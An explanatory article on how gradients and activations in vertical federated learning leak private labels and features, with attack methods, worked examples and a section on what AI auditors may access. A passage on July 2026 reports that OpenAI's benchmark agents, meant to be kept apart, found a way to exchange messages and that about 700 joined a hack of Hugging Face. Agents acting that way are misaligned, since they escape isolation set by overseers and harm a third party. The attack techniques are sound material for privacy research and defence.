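# Label and feature leakage in vertical federated learning, and what gradients and activations reveal to AI auditors

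## What the parties exchange, and what an auditor receives

In vertical federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. It suits organisations that hold different information about the same people. For example, a bank and a retailer in one town share many customers, but the bank knows their debts and the retailer knows their shopping. If their data were joined in a table with one row per customer, each party would hold some of the columns. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, contrasts this with horizontal federated learning, where the parties hold the same columns for different rows, as when Google trains a next-word predictor on many people's phones. In horizontal federated learning the parties exchange updates to one shared model, whereas in vertical federated learning each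 party keeps its own model and the parties exchange what those models compute for each row.

The parties exchange activations, which one part of a neural network passes forward to the next, and gradients, which come back during training as corrections. Attackers have recovered both labels and features from these signals, even though neither is raw data. Outside auditors of AI systems now ask the owners for activations and gradients too. Whether an audit leaks data in the same way largely depends on whose records went through the model to produce the signals.

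### One training step

*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) works through the standard example, which is advertising. A media platform shows an advertiser's ads to its users and charges the advertiser for each user who clicks and then buys. The platform knows what each user has viewed, but only the advertiser knows who bought, because purchases happen on the advertiser's own site. A model that predicts purchases is trained on the platform's columns as inputs (the features) and the advertiser's column as the answers to learn from (the labels), so the platform is the feature party and the advertiser is the label party.

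Before training, the two companies find the users they share by running private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that gives both sides the identifiers common to their lists and keeps the other entries hidden. They then align their records so that each row refers to the same person in both datasets.

They then divide a neural network between them. Such a network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers, and each layer transforms the list by means of adjustable numbers, its weights. The platform runs the first layers, the bottom model. The advertiser runs the rest, the top model. The boundary is the cut layer, and training a network across it is split learning. For a user $i$, one step goes like this:

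1. The platform runs the user's features $x_i$ through the bottom model $G$, whose weights are $\theta$. The result is the activation $H_i = G(x_i;\theta)$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and the platform sends it to the advertiser.
2. The advertiser runs $H_i$ through the top model $F$, whose weights are $\psi$. For a yes-or-no question the output is a single number, the logit $z_i = F(H_i;\psi)$, which the advertiser converts into a predicted probability of purchase, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-z_i})$.
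3. The advertiser compares $p_i$ with the true label $y_i$, which is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, and computes the loss $\ell_i = -y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)$. The loss is small when the prediction was confident and right, and large when it was confident and wrong.
4. Working backwards through its own layers, the advertiser finds how the loss would change with each of its weights and adjusts $\psi$ accordingly. It also computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and returns it to the platform:

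$$g_i = \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial H_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_{H}F(H_i;\psi)$$

5. The platform carries the calculation on through the bottom model. It adds up $g_i \cdot \partial H_i/\partial\theta$ over all the users in the batch, which gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$, and moves its weights a small distance the other way.

In the fourth step, $\nabla_H F$ is the set of derivatives of the top model's output with respect to each number in $H_i$. Each derivative measures how much the logit would change if that number changed slightly. The parties repeat the cycle with fresh batches until the model stops improving. When several feature parties take part, each has its own bottom model $G_k$ with weights $\theta_k$, sends its own activation $H_{i,k}$ and receives its own gradient $g_{i,k}$.

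No viewing record or purchase record has left its owner. But the first factor of $g_i$ contains the label $y_i$, and the platform knows which user each $g_i$ belongs to because it chose the batch. Li and colleagues explain why the advertiser cannot hide this information by averaging or shuffling the gradients. For a batch of $B$ users, the advertiser returns a matrix with $B$ rows, each the derivative with respect to a different user's activation. In the fifth step, the platform must match every row to the right user to compute its own gradient correctly. In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, a party can sum its weight updates over many records before it sends anything. The forward message in the vertical case is also tied to an individual user. The advertiser receives, for a user it can name, a vector that the platform computed from that user's private viewing history.

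An attacker in this setting doesn't have to break any rules. Li and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious platform, which picks its batches fairly and sends correct activations, but tries to guess the labels from the gradients it gets back. After training, each party still holds only its own piece of the model, so the two must cooperate on every prediction. The platform keeps sending activations to the advertiser but no longer receives gradients.

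How much $g_i$ reveals about the label depends partly on the top model, for which Liu and colleagues distinguish two designs, aggVFL and splitVFL. In aggVFL the top model has no trainable weights and only combines the parties' outputs, for instance by adding them up and converting the sum into a probability. If each party sends a single number and $z_i = \sum_k H_{i,k}$, the derivative of the logit with respect to each output is 1, and the formula above becomes $g_{i,k} = p_i - y_i$. Every feature party then receives the same number, whose sign alone reveals the label. In splitVFL the top model is a network with weights $\psi$ that the label party also trains. The second factor in the formula then depends on weights that the feature party never sees, and a curious platform has to infer the label from the length or direction of a vector. In either design, the label party can have features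 and a bottom model of its own, or it can bring only labels and act as a central server.

### What an auditor may see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as a structured evaluation that looks for risks by checking how well a model and the methods behind it meet particular criteria. In an external audit, the examiner is a body other than the model owner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding audit for the companies with the most capable models, in which third parties with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would verify the companies' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards.

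The level of access determines what the auditor receives. Casper and colleagues take three levels from software testing and add two of their own, "de facto white-box" and "outside-the-box".

| Access | Signals the auditor gets | Work it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for the inputs it submits | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well: the probabilities of possible outputs, input embeddings, some activations | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
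| De facto white-box | Results of any procedure it runs on the model, though it cannot copy the weights | Attacks that follow gradients, study of the model's inner mechanisms, further training (fine-tuning) |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients | The same, with the weights in hand |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, findings of internal tests | Review of the data and of how the owner built the model |

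The last row differs in kind from the others, because someone could have every weight of a model and no training data, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues treat the two as separate grants of access. Other papers are less strict. Brundage and colleagues place training data under outside-the-box access in their table of levels, but include it in their glossary entry for white-box access. Definitions of grey-box access also differ. Brundage and colleagues count a model's written reasoning as grey-box, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow that an evaluator with black-box access may sometimes see it. A contract that promises "white-box access" therefore leaves open whether the auditor will ever receive training records, which is the first thing to establish when assessing privacy.

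European rules do not settle the matter. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, companies that sign must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code leaves these terms without practical content, and propose three levels to fill them:

- AL1, black-box access with minimal information about the model, which might do for a minor update.
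- AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, for releases that bring a significant jump in capability.
- AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, for step-changes in capability or for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation.

### Whose records went through the model

The levels of access describe the kind of signal an auditor receives, but not where the input came from. The source matters because an activation $H = G(x;\theta)$ depends on both the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$, and the weights depend on the training data $D$. A person's record can therefore reach an auditor directly, as $x$, or indirectly, through whatever trace training left in $\theta$.

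An auditor that writes the input itself, for example to provoke a model into harmful answers or to run its own benchmark, learns nothing about $x$ from $H$, because it already has $x$. The same holds for the gradient with respect to the activation. In the advertising example, the factor $p_i - y_i$ reveals information because the platform lacks $y_i$, but an auditor that writes both the question and the correct answer already has the label. Training data can then leak only through the second path, which is what the model has memorised. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that training data has been extracted from a model through an ordinary programming interface, with no view of the internals.

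Other signals come from users' records. An auditor may ask for logs of a deployed system, or for the activations that real conversations produced, to see how the model behaves outside a test. Here $x$ is a user's record and $H$ is a direct function of it. The auditor is in the same position as the advertiser who receives the platform's activations, so the research on recovering private features applies with little adjustment.

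Training records are the remaining source. The owner might run part of the training set through the model for the auditor, or provide gradients saved from the training run. This case is the closest to vertical federated learning, where every signal exchanged during training comes from a training record and both parties know whose record it is. An auditor that receives the training set itself already has the raw data, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

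Some cases fall between these, such as a test set that the owner draws from real customers who appear in neither the logs nor the training data. If the auditor did not already have a record, that record is exposed in the same way as a user's, even if the file is called a test set.

An auditor's level of access to a model is independent of where the data it examines comes from, so deeper access does not necessarily reveal more about people. An auditor with black-box access and a week of customers' chat logs can read what those customers wrote. An auditor that has all the weights but runs only its own prompts can learn about people's records only from what the weights retain, although full access gives it better tools for extracting that information.

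### How much access auditors have in late 2026

Auditors mostly have little access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that outside researchers often rely on black-box interaction with deployed systems, while full access tends to stay with the companies' internal teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that access depended on the developer's discretion, and that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or model internals. Evaluators may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

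In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter written in reply, backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for such placements. In the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that findings would reveal trade secrets or that staff would carry them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at a second at the same time. Reuters does not mention concern for the people whose data the models learned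 from, though Goyal and colleagues list personal and sensitive information among companies' reasons for holding back.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026 and met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to set up its own team and engage an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments Stan lists specifies what an auditor may see, so a model's owner still decides whether to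 grant access to activations, gradients and weights. In late November, Goyal and colleagues still described the dispute over access as unresolved.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack led to the most serious test of outside scrutiny so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the only external inquiry. Two staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. They established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to exchange messages, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

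METR's investigation was limited to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies. The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account, and it capped verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning at thirty. METR still thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. It credited OpenAI with inviting the team back twice and sharing more data on request, and reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its text notes otherwise. It also admitted that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected its judgment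 calls in drafting.

The evidence was text. METR names two main sources: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and a dump of 1.2 million entries from the cache the agents used as a message board. It lists no activations or gradients. The transcripts came from benchmark tasks that OpenAI had set, so the inputs were not customers' conversations or training records.

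## How returned gradients reveal labels

The gradient that the advertiser returns for user $i$ is $g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_H F(H_i;\psi)$. Its first factor, the predicted probability minus the label, is called the residue. It comes from the way the loss depends on the logit. Since $dp_i/dz_i = p_i(1-p_i)$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial z_i} = \left(-\frac{y_i}{p_i}+\frac{1-y_i}{1-p_i}\right)p_i(1-p_i) = p_i - y_i$$

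For a given activation, the top model's gradient $\nabla_H F$ does not depend on whether the user bought anything, so the label affects $g_i$ only through the residue.

A predicted probability $p_i$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residue is negative for a buyer ($p_i - 1$) and positive for a non-buyer ($p_i$). The label therefore determines the direction of $g_i$, which points directly against the top model's gradient for a buyer and along it for a non-buyer. The label also affects the length of $g_i$, because the residue has size $1-p_i$ for a buyer and $p_i$ for a non-buyer. These sizes are equal only when $p_i = 0.5$.

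Suppose that activations have two numbers and the top model is linear, $F(H) = 2H_1 - H_2$. Its gradient is then $w = (2,-1)$ for every user. Take two users to whom the model gives the same probability of purchase, 0.1, only one of whom buys:

| User | Residue | Returned gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer ($y=1$) | $0.1-1=-0.9$ | $(-1.8,\ 0.9)$ | 2.01 |
| Non-buyer ($y=0$) | $0.1-0=0.1$ | $(0.2,\ -0.1)$ | 0.22 |

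The platform doesn't know $w$ or the predictions, but it can see that one vector is nine times as long as the other and points in the opposite direction.

### Attacks on length and direction

Li and colleagues designed an attack based on each of these differences. In both attacks, the platform scores every gradient and guesses that users whose gradients have high scores are buyers.

The norm attack uses the length of the gradient as the score:

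$$\|g_i\| = |p_i - y_i|\cdot\|\nabla_H F(H_i;\psi)\|$$

Inferring labels from the length of returned gradients works if residues tend to be larger for buyers and the top model's gradient has about the same length in both classes. Li and colleagues expect larger residues for the positive class when it is more ambiguous than the negative class. People with no interest in a product almost never buy it, and a model learns to predict that with confidence. Interested people buy only some of the time, so the model rarely predicts a purchase with confidence. The same holds for many diseases.

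The cosine attack compares directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and $-1$ when they point opposite ways. For users $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(g_a,g_b)=\operatorname{sgn}(p_a-y_a)\,\operatorname{sgn}(p_b-y_b)\,\cos(\nabla_H F_a,\nabla_H F_b)$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ is the sign of a number. The two signs multiply to 1 if the users have the same label and to $-1$ if they do not. If the last cosine is always positive, the left-hand side shows which users belong together, however confident or mistaken the model is about them. In the linear example the last cosine is always exactly 1.

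For a deeper top model, a positive last cosine is an assumption. Li and colleagues attribute it to the activation functions between the layers, which in most networks never decrease as their input grows. That doesn't guarantee a positive cosine, because the top model's weights can have either sign. For example, two units with the most common activation function, ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, can form a top model that computes $|h|$. Its gradient is $+1$ on one side of zero and $-1$ on the other. Li and colleagues' measurements on advertising data support the assumption better, because the top model's gradients did form acute angles.

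Comparing gradient directions sorts users into two groups without showing which group bought. The platform can identify the buyers by counting, since it can safely guess that they are the smaller group. Li and colleagues note that the share of users who go on to purchase is rarely above 30%. If the classes were perfectly balanced, counting would fail, but one known buyer would be enough to label both groups. In their experiments, Li and colleagues give the attacker one known buyer and score each user by the cosine similarity between that user's gradient and the known buyer's. This makes the attack somewhat stronger than the one a real platform would start with. They chose it because a defence that withstands it also withstands the weaker attack.

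### Measuring the leak

An attacker must pick a threshold to turn scores into guesses, and the success rate depends on that choice. Li and colleagues avoid this dependence by measuring performance across all thresholds. For a threshold $t$, let $\mathrm{TPR}(t)$ be the share of positive records that score above $t$ and $\mathrm{FPR}(t)$ the share of negative records that do. As $t$ falls, the point $(\mathrm{FPR},\mathrm{TPR})$ traces a curve from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The leak AUC is the area under this curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive record scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half.

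Suppose the top model is still linear, two buyers have predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and three non-buyers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The residues have sizes 0.9 and 0.5 for the buyers, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for the non-buyers. The buyer has the longer gradient in five of the six possible pairs of a buyer and a non-buyer, so the norm attack has a leak AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83. The cosine attack ranks all six pairs correctly, so its leak AUC is 1.

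Computing a leak AUC requires the true labels, so it is a tool for researchers and for label parties that want to test their own exposure. Li and colleagues compute it for each batch and summarise a training run with the 95th percentile of the batch values instead of the mean, because labels that leak at one stage of training remain exposed afterwards.

Li and colleagues ran one of their tests on Criteo, a large set of advertising records. The feature party ran the input layers and the next three layers of a network that predicts users' responses to ads. The label party ran the rest and also processed its own input features. Li and colleagues measured the leak every 100 training steps, up to step 500. The norm leak AUC was above 0.9 every time, and the cosine leak AUC was 1. The feature party could thus have recovered the labels by step 100, long before the model predicted well.

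Another test used ISIC, a collection of skin images labelled for melanoma. Fewer than 2% of its 33,126 images are positive, so a typical batch might contain none. Li and colleagues kept all 584 positive images and drew nine times as many negative ones, which raised the share of positives to 10%. Both attacks had a leak AUC of about 1 throughout training. Because the proportions were changed, the test shows that the leak can occur but is weaker evidence of how often it would occur in a hospital's own data. A second advertising dataset, Avazu, gave similar results.

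The leak does not stop at the cut layer, because the feature party carries the gradient back through its own layers. If $A_i$ is the output of its first layer, the gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial A_i} = (p_i-y_i)\left(\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial A_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_H F(H_i;\psi)$$

The residue is a single number, so it passes through every layer unchanged and still scales or flips the whole gradient vector. On ISIC, the gradients at the feature party's first layer revealed the labels almost as completely as those at the cut layer. The feature party computes these first-layer gradients itself, so they add no label information to what is already in $g_i$. But a defence such as Marvell, the noise that Li and colleagues designed, has to protect the labels at every layer whose gradients the attacker can compute. Someone who received gradients only from an early layer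 would still receive the residue.

### When length stops working

Suppose a model gives every buyer a probability of 0.9 and every non-buyer 0.1. All residues then have size 0.1, so length can't distinguish the classes, though direction still separates them completely. The norm attack therefore weakens as the model becomes equally sure of both classes.

The norm attack is more likely to fail when the classes are balanced, but it can still work. An appendix by Li and colleagues contains a counterexample to the claim in *ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) that the attack works only on two-class problems with a high imbalance. In the counterexample, half of all records are positive and lie evenly between 0 and 1 on a line. A tenth of the negative records lie in the same stretch, and the rest lie between 1 and 2. The best possible model predicts "positive" with probability 10/11 in the first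 stretch and 0 in the second. Every positive record then has a residue of size 1/11, while 90% of the negative records have a residue of 0. The other 10% of negatives have a residue of size 10/11, larger than that of any positive record, so the norm attack would score 0.9 rather than 1. The attack depends on the model being less sure about one class than the other, which is usually, but not always, due to imbalance.

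Longer training does not protect labels when the uncertainty lies in the data. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the norm attack on a log of ad clicks and purchases in which 90% of the labels were zero. They found that the attack became more accurate in later passes through the data, as the difference in gradient length between the classes grew.

### When the top model only adds

An attacker needs none of these assumptions in aggVFL, where the top model has no weights of its own. Suppose there are several classes and each party's bottom model outputs one number per class. The label party adds up the parties' numbers to get a total $h_j$ for each class $j$, and turns the totals into probabilities with the softmax function, $s_j = e^{h_j}/\sum_v e^{h_v}$. The loss for a record whose true class is $y$ is $-\log s_y = -h_y + \log\sum_v e^{h_v}$. Differentiating gives

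$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} s_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y\\ s_j & \text{if } j \neq y\end{cases}$$

Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so only the true class has a negative entry in this vector. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third is correct, the gradient is $(0.2,\ 0.5,\ -0.7)$. The attacker can read the label from the negative entry even though the model predicted the second class. As in the two-class case, every feature party receives the same gradient.

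Fu, Zhang and colleagues described this attack, direct label inference, in *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. It needs no labelled examples and no guess about which class is rarer. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) state as a lemma that, under softmax and cross-entropy, knowing this gradient is equivalent to knowing the label. In their tests the attack recovered every label.

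### More classes, and labels that are numbers

A trained top model hides the class-by-class vector, and with more than two classes no single sign reveals the label. One way round this is to break the protocol. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by Bai and colleagues in which the feature party replaces one record's activation with another's. The returned gradient is larger when the two records belong to different classes.

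An honest-but-curious party can instead imitate the half of the network it cannot see. In ExPLoit, the attack by Kariyappa and Qureshi, the feature party saves the activation and the returned gradient for every record. It sets up a stand-in for the top model with random weights, and a stand-in label for each record. Then it replays the training step and adjusts weights and labels together until the simulated gradients $g'_i$ match the real ones. It minimises

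$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i-g'_i\| + \lambda_{1}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CE}(y'_i,p'_i)]}{\mathrm{Ent}(P_y)} + \lambda_{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_y\,\|\,P_{y'})$$

The middle term is the cross-entropy between the stand-in labels and the stand-in model's predictions, divided by the entropy of the class proportions. It pushes each stand-in label towards a single class and the predictions towards the labels. The last term makes the overall mix of stand-in labels match the label prior $P_y$, the known class proportions. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each term. The attacker cannot check its guesses against true labels, so it repeats the procedure with up to 500 settings and keeps the labels from the run whose gradients match best.

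On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, ExPLoit recovered 99.96% of the labels. UnSplit, an earlier attack that matched gradients without ExPLoit's extra terms, recovered 10.99%, about what random guessing would give. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, ExPLoit recovered 94.38% after ten passes through the data but only about 31% after one. It does better later in training because its stand-in for the top model is fixed, and the real top model changes more slowly by then. When the label party ran more of the network, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 65.74%.

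Kariyappa and Qureshi calculated these percentages by scoring how well ExPLoit sorted the records into groups of the same class. This is slightly weaker than recovering the labels, because ExPLoit doesn't identify the class of each group. Where all classes are equally common, the attacker would still need an example or some outside knowledge to identify each group's class.

When labels are quantities, such as a house price or a customer's spending, there are no classes to separate. With squared error, the factor multiplying the top model's gradient is proportional to the prediction error, and an attacker who does not know the prediction cannot convert that error into a label. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Inference Attack against Split Learning under Regression Setting*, match gradients much as ExPLoit does, but give the attacker true labels for up to 1% of the records. They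 also assume that training is nearly finished, so the real predictions are close to the labels.

On a set of 16,000 Californian house prices, with values from 0.15 to 5, the attack missed by 0.11 on average after learning 40 true labels. A stand-in model trained on the same 40 labels without the gradients missed by 2.64. The other datasets support the finding less well. The average error on electricity output was 5.35%, but all the labels lay between 420 and 496, so someone who always answered 458 would never be wrong by more than about 9%. For Boston house prices, Xie and colleagues give an average error of 3.47%, which is inconsistent with their other figures, because an average miss of 2.31 on prices of at most 50 is an error of at least 4.6%.

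The loss function suggests that the attacker was learning the top model. Xie and colleagues trained with absolute error, whose derivative is only $+1$ or $-1$. Each returned gradient therefore shows the slope of the top model and whether the prediction was too high or too low, but not by how much. An attacker with enough slopes can rebuild the top model up to a constant, use a few known labels to fix the constant, and then predict labels about as well as the real model does. The errors fit this interpretation. The attack's error was 2.31 on the Boston data and 0.11 on the California data, compared with test errors of 2.24 and 0.08 for the jointly trained models.

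### Gradients summed over a batch

One remedy is to hide the gradients of individual records. In the protocol that the survey by Liu and colleagues calls standard, the parties encrypt the activations and gradients they exchange with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The feature party multiplies each encrypted gradient by its own derivatives and adds up the results without being able to read them. A key holder then decrypts only the total, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the feature party's weights. This total can still reveal information about the labels, because the feature party knows the derivatives that went into it.

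The simplest case is logistic regression, where the bottom model multiplies each feature by a weight and the top model adds the parties' results. The derivative of the output with respect to the weights is then the feature vector $x_i$ itself, and the total for a batch of $B$ records is

$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

The feature party knows $q$ and every $x_i$, so only the $B$ residues are unknown. Each of its $m$ features gives one linear equation. If $m$ is at least $B$ and no record's features are a linear combination of the others', the equations have exactly one solution. For instance, suppose two records have features $(1,2)$ and $(3,1)$, and the total is $(0,-1.5)$. Then $r_1+3r_2=0$ and $2r_1+r_2=-1.5$, so $r_1=-0.9$ and $r_2=0.3$. A negative residue means a positive label, so the first record is positive and the second is negative. Averaging instead of summing would halve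 both residues without changing their signs.

*Residue-based Label Protection Mechanisms in Vertical Logistic Regression* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents this as an attack on a widely used protocol. *Parallel Distributed Logistic Regression for Vertical Federated Learning without Third-Party Coordinator* (2019) had already stated the condition $m \geq B$ when analysing the security of its own design. Tan and colleagues think the condition often holds, since companies may have thousands of features and prefer small batches for faster training. The attacker must also know which records are in the batch, and one of Tan and colleagues' countermeasures conceals this. The attacker does not need to know the predictions or anything about the other party's features.

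When there are more records than features, many sets of residues produce the same total. In *A Framework for Evaluating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Vertical Federated Learning*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2022) propose that the attacker estimate the residues by least squares, choosing values that minimise $\|\sum_i r_i x_i - q\|^2$. This always yields an estimate, but it is no longer certain to be correct.

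Liu, Zou and colleagues extend the argument to neural networks whose outputs the top model only adds together. If the last layer of the feature party's bottom model takes in $M$ numbers and there are $C$ classes, the layer's weight gradient is a $C \times M$ matrix, $Q = UA$. The feature party knows $A$, which contains the layer's inputs for the $B$ records in the batch, but not $U$, which contains the gradients of the individual records. It can solve for $U$ exactly when the batch is no larger than the rank of $A$, which cannot exceed $M$. Direct label inference then gives every label.

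Larger batches leave many solutions, but most of them are impossible. Every record's column in $U$ must have exactly one negative entry, and its entries must sum to zero. The attacker also doesn't need the exact values, only the position of the negative entry. So Liu, Zou and colleagues search for labels by gradient inversion. The feature party invents a label and an output of the other party for each record, computes the batch gradient that these would produce, and adjusts its inventions until the result matches the real total. They tested this on photographs cut in half, with one half at each party:

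| Batch size | Labels recovered, CIFAR-10 | Labels recovered, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

The attacker had no labelled examples, yet summing over two thousand records hid only about one label in ten. More classes helped the attacker at first, probably because fewer combinations of labels fit the same total, but on another dataset accuracy fell again as the number of classes approached 81.

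These results depend on a top model that only adds its inputs together. For a trained top model, the survey by Liu and colleagues gives a general formula in which the attacker must also guess the model's weights. A penalty keeps the guessed labels close to a known label prior. The survey cites ExPLoit for this formula and lists it among the attacks that use gradients totaled over a batch, although ExPLoit as published uses a separate gradient for each record. Its high accuracy is therefore not evidence that a label prior is enough when the attacker sees only batch totals and doesn't know the top model's weights.

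In *LEA*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) claim to cover that combination with a different method. The feature party first sorts its own records into as many clusters as there are classes. It then tries different ways of assigning labels to clusters, trains a simulated model for one round under each, and keeps the assignment whose gradients are closest in direction to the real ones. There are $n!$ assignments for $n$ classes, so the attack breaks the problem into two-class comparisons, which reduces the work to the order of $n^3$. Jiang and colleagues report a 50% to 90% improvement in accuracy over earlier attacks when the attacker has no labelled data.

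The method can be no more accurate than its clusters, and it fails if a party's features do not separate naturally by class. With a trained top model, it also requires the real and simulated weights to start with the same sign. Jiang and colleagues ensured this by making them all positive. Networks normally start from random weights of both signs, so a label party that follows ordinary practice would not meet this condition.

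## How the trained model reveals labels without the gradients

Attacks on returned gradients need a signal computed from the record whose label the attacker wants. But a feature party also keeps its own bottom model after training. Training has shaped the model's weights $\theta$ so that its activations help predict the labels, and the party can run any record through the model, including records not used in training. Encrypting the exchanged signals does not remove this advantage. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a protocol under which each party sees only its final local model, which is all the next attack requires.

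### Model completion

Fu and colleagues call this attack model completion. The feature party adds a few new layers, called the inference head, to its trained bottom model so that the completed model outputs a score for each class. It then trains the completed model on a few records whose labels it knows. Because it has so few labels, it uses semi-supervised learning, in which the model also trains on its own predicted labels for the unlabelled records. In the passive version, the feature party is honest-but-curious.

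In the image tests, each party held half of every picture. The attacker knew four labels per class for the two image datasets, ten per class for Yahoo Answers (questions sorted by topic) and fifty per class for the Criteo advertising records:

| Dataset | Known labels | Passive attack, training records | Passive attack, new records | Active attack, training records | Joint model, new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
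| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 80.2% | 63.0% | 84.8% | 82.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 72.1% | 54.4% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 63.4% | 63.7% | 64.2% | 71.7% |
| Criteo | 100 | 68.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% |

Most of the attack's accuracy on images comes from the trained bottom model. Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with a randomly weighted bottom model, using the same labels and training method. With 40 labels, accuracy on the training records fell from 80.2% to 17.0%. With only ten labels, one per class, accuracy was 65.5% with the trained bottom model and 11.6% with the random one, which is barely better than guessing.

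On CIFAR-10 the attack was 17 percentage points more accurate on the images used in joint training than on new ones, although the attacker knew the labels of only 40 training images. With the random bottom model, accuracy on the two sets was almost the same (17.0% against 16.8%). So the trained weights held information about the labels of particular training records, as well as a general ability to recognise the image classes. On Yahoo Answers and Criteo the difference was half a percentage point or less, and the attacker gained little more than a good predictor.

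In the active version, the feature party cheats during training by replacing the usual rule for updating its weights. The new rule enlarges a weight's step while successive updates point the same way and shrinks it when they alternate. Its bottom model improves faster than the others, and the top model comes to rely on it more. The joint model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.4 points, which a label party might not notice. The extra influence matters most to an attacker with few features. With an eighth of the Criteo features, the passive attack hardly worked, while the active one reached about 60%.

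Adding parties weakens the attack. On a set of breast-tissue images, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive guesses that are right. The score rose to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that another party also held.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can get labelled records. Fu and colleagues think it is easy, since a company could buy labels from its own employees. Liu, Zou and colleagues object that a balanced set of labelled records can be difficult or impossible to obtain. It probably depends on the label. An advertising platform could make a few purchases itself and note which accounts it used, but a company that supplies data for a cancer model can't get labels this way.

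### Grouping the activations

An attacker without any labels can look for groups in the activations instead. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe a spectral attack for two classes, which works on one batch at a time:

1. Compute the mean activation $\mu$ of the batch.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most (the top singular vector of their covariance matrix).
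3. Score each record by its distance from the mean along that direction, $s_i = |\langle H_i-\mu,\,v\rangle|$.
4. Split the scores into two clusters and call the smaller one positive.

The attack relies on the mean lying close to the larger class. Suppose nine in ten activations are at 0 on a line and the rest are at 10. The mean is 1, so the common records score 1 and the rare ones score 9. If the classes were equally large, the mean would be 5 and every record would score 5. Dropping the absolute value, as the algorithm listed by Sun and colleagues does, separates the groups again. But a singular vector can point either way, so the sign doesn't show which group is positive. Sun and colleagues label the higher-scoring cluster positive, which worked on balanced Criteo data, but there is no general reason why it should.

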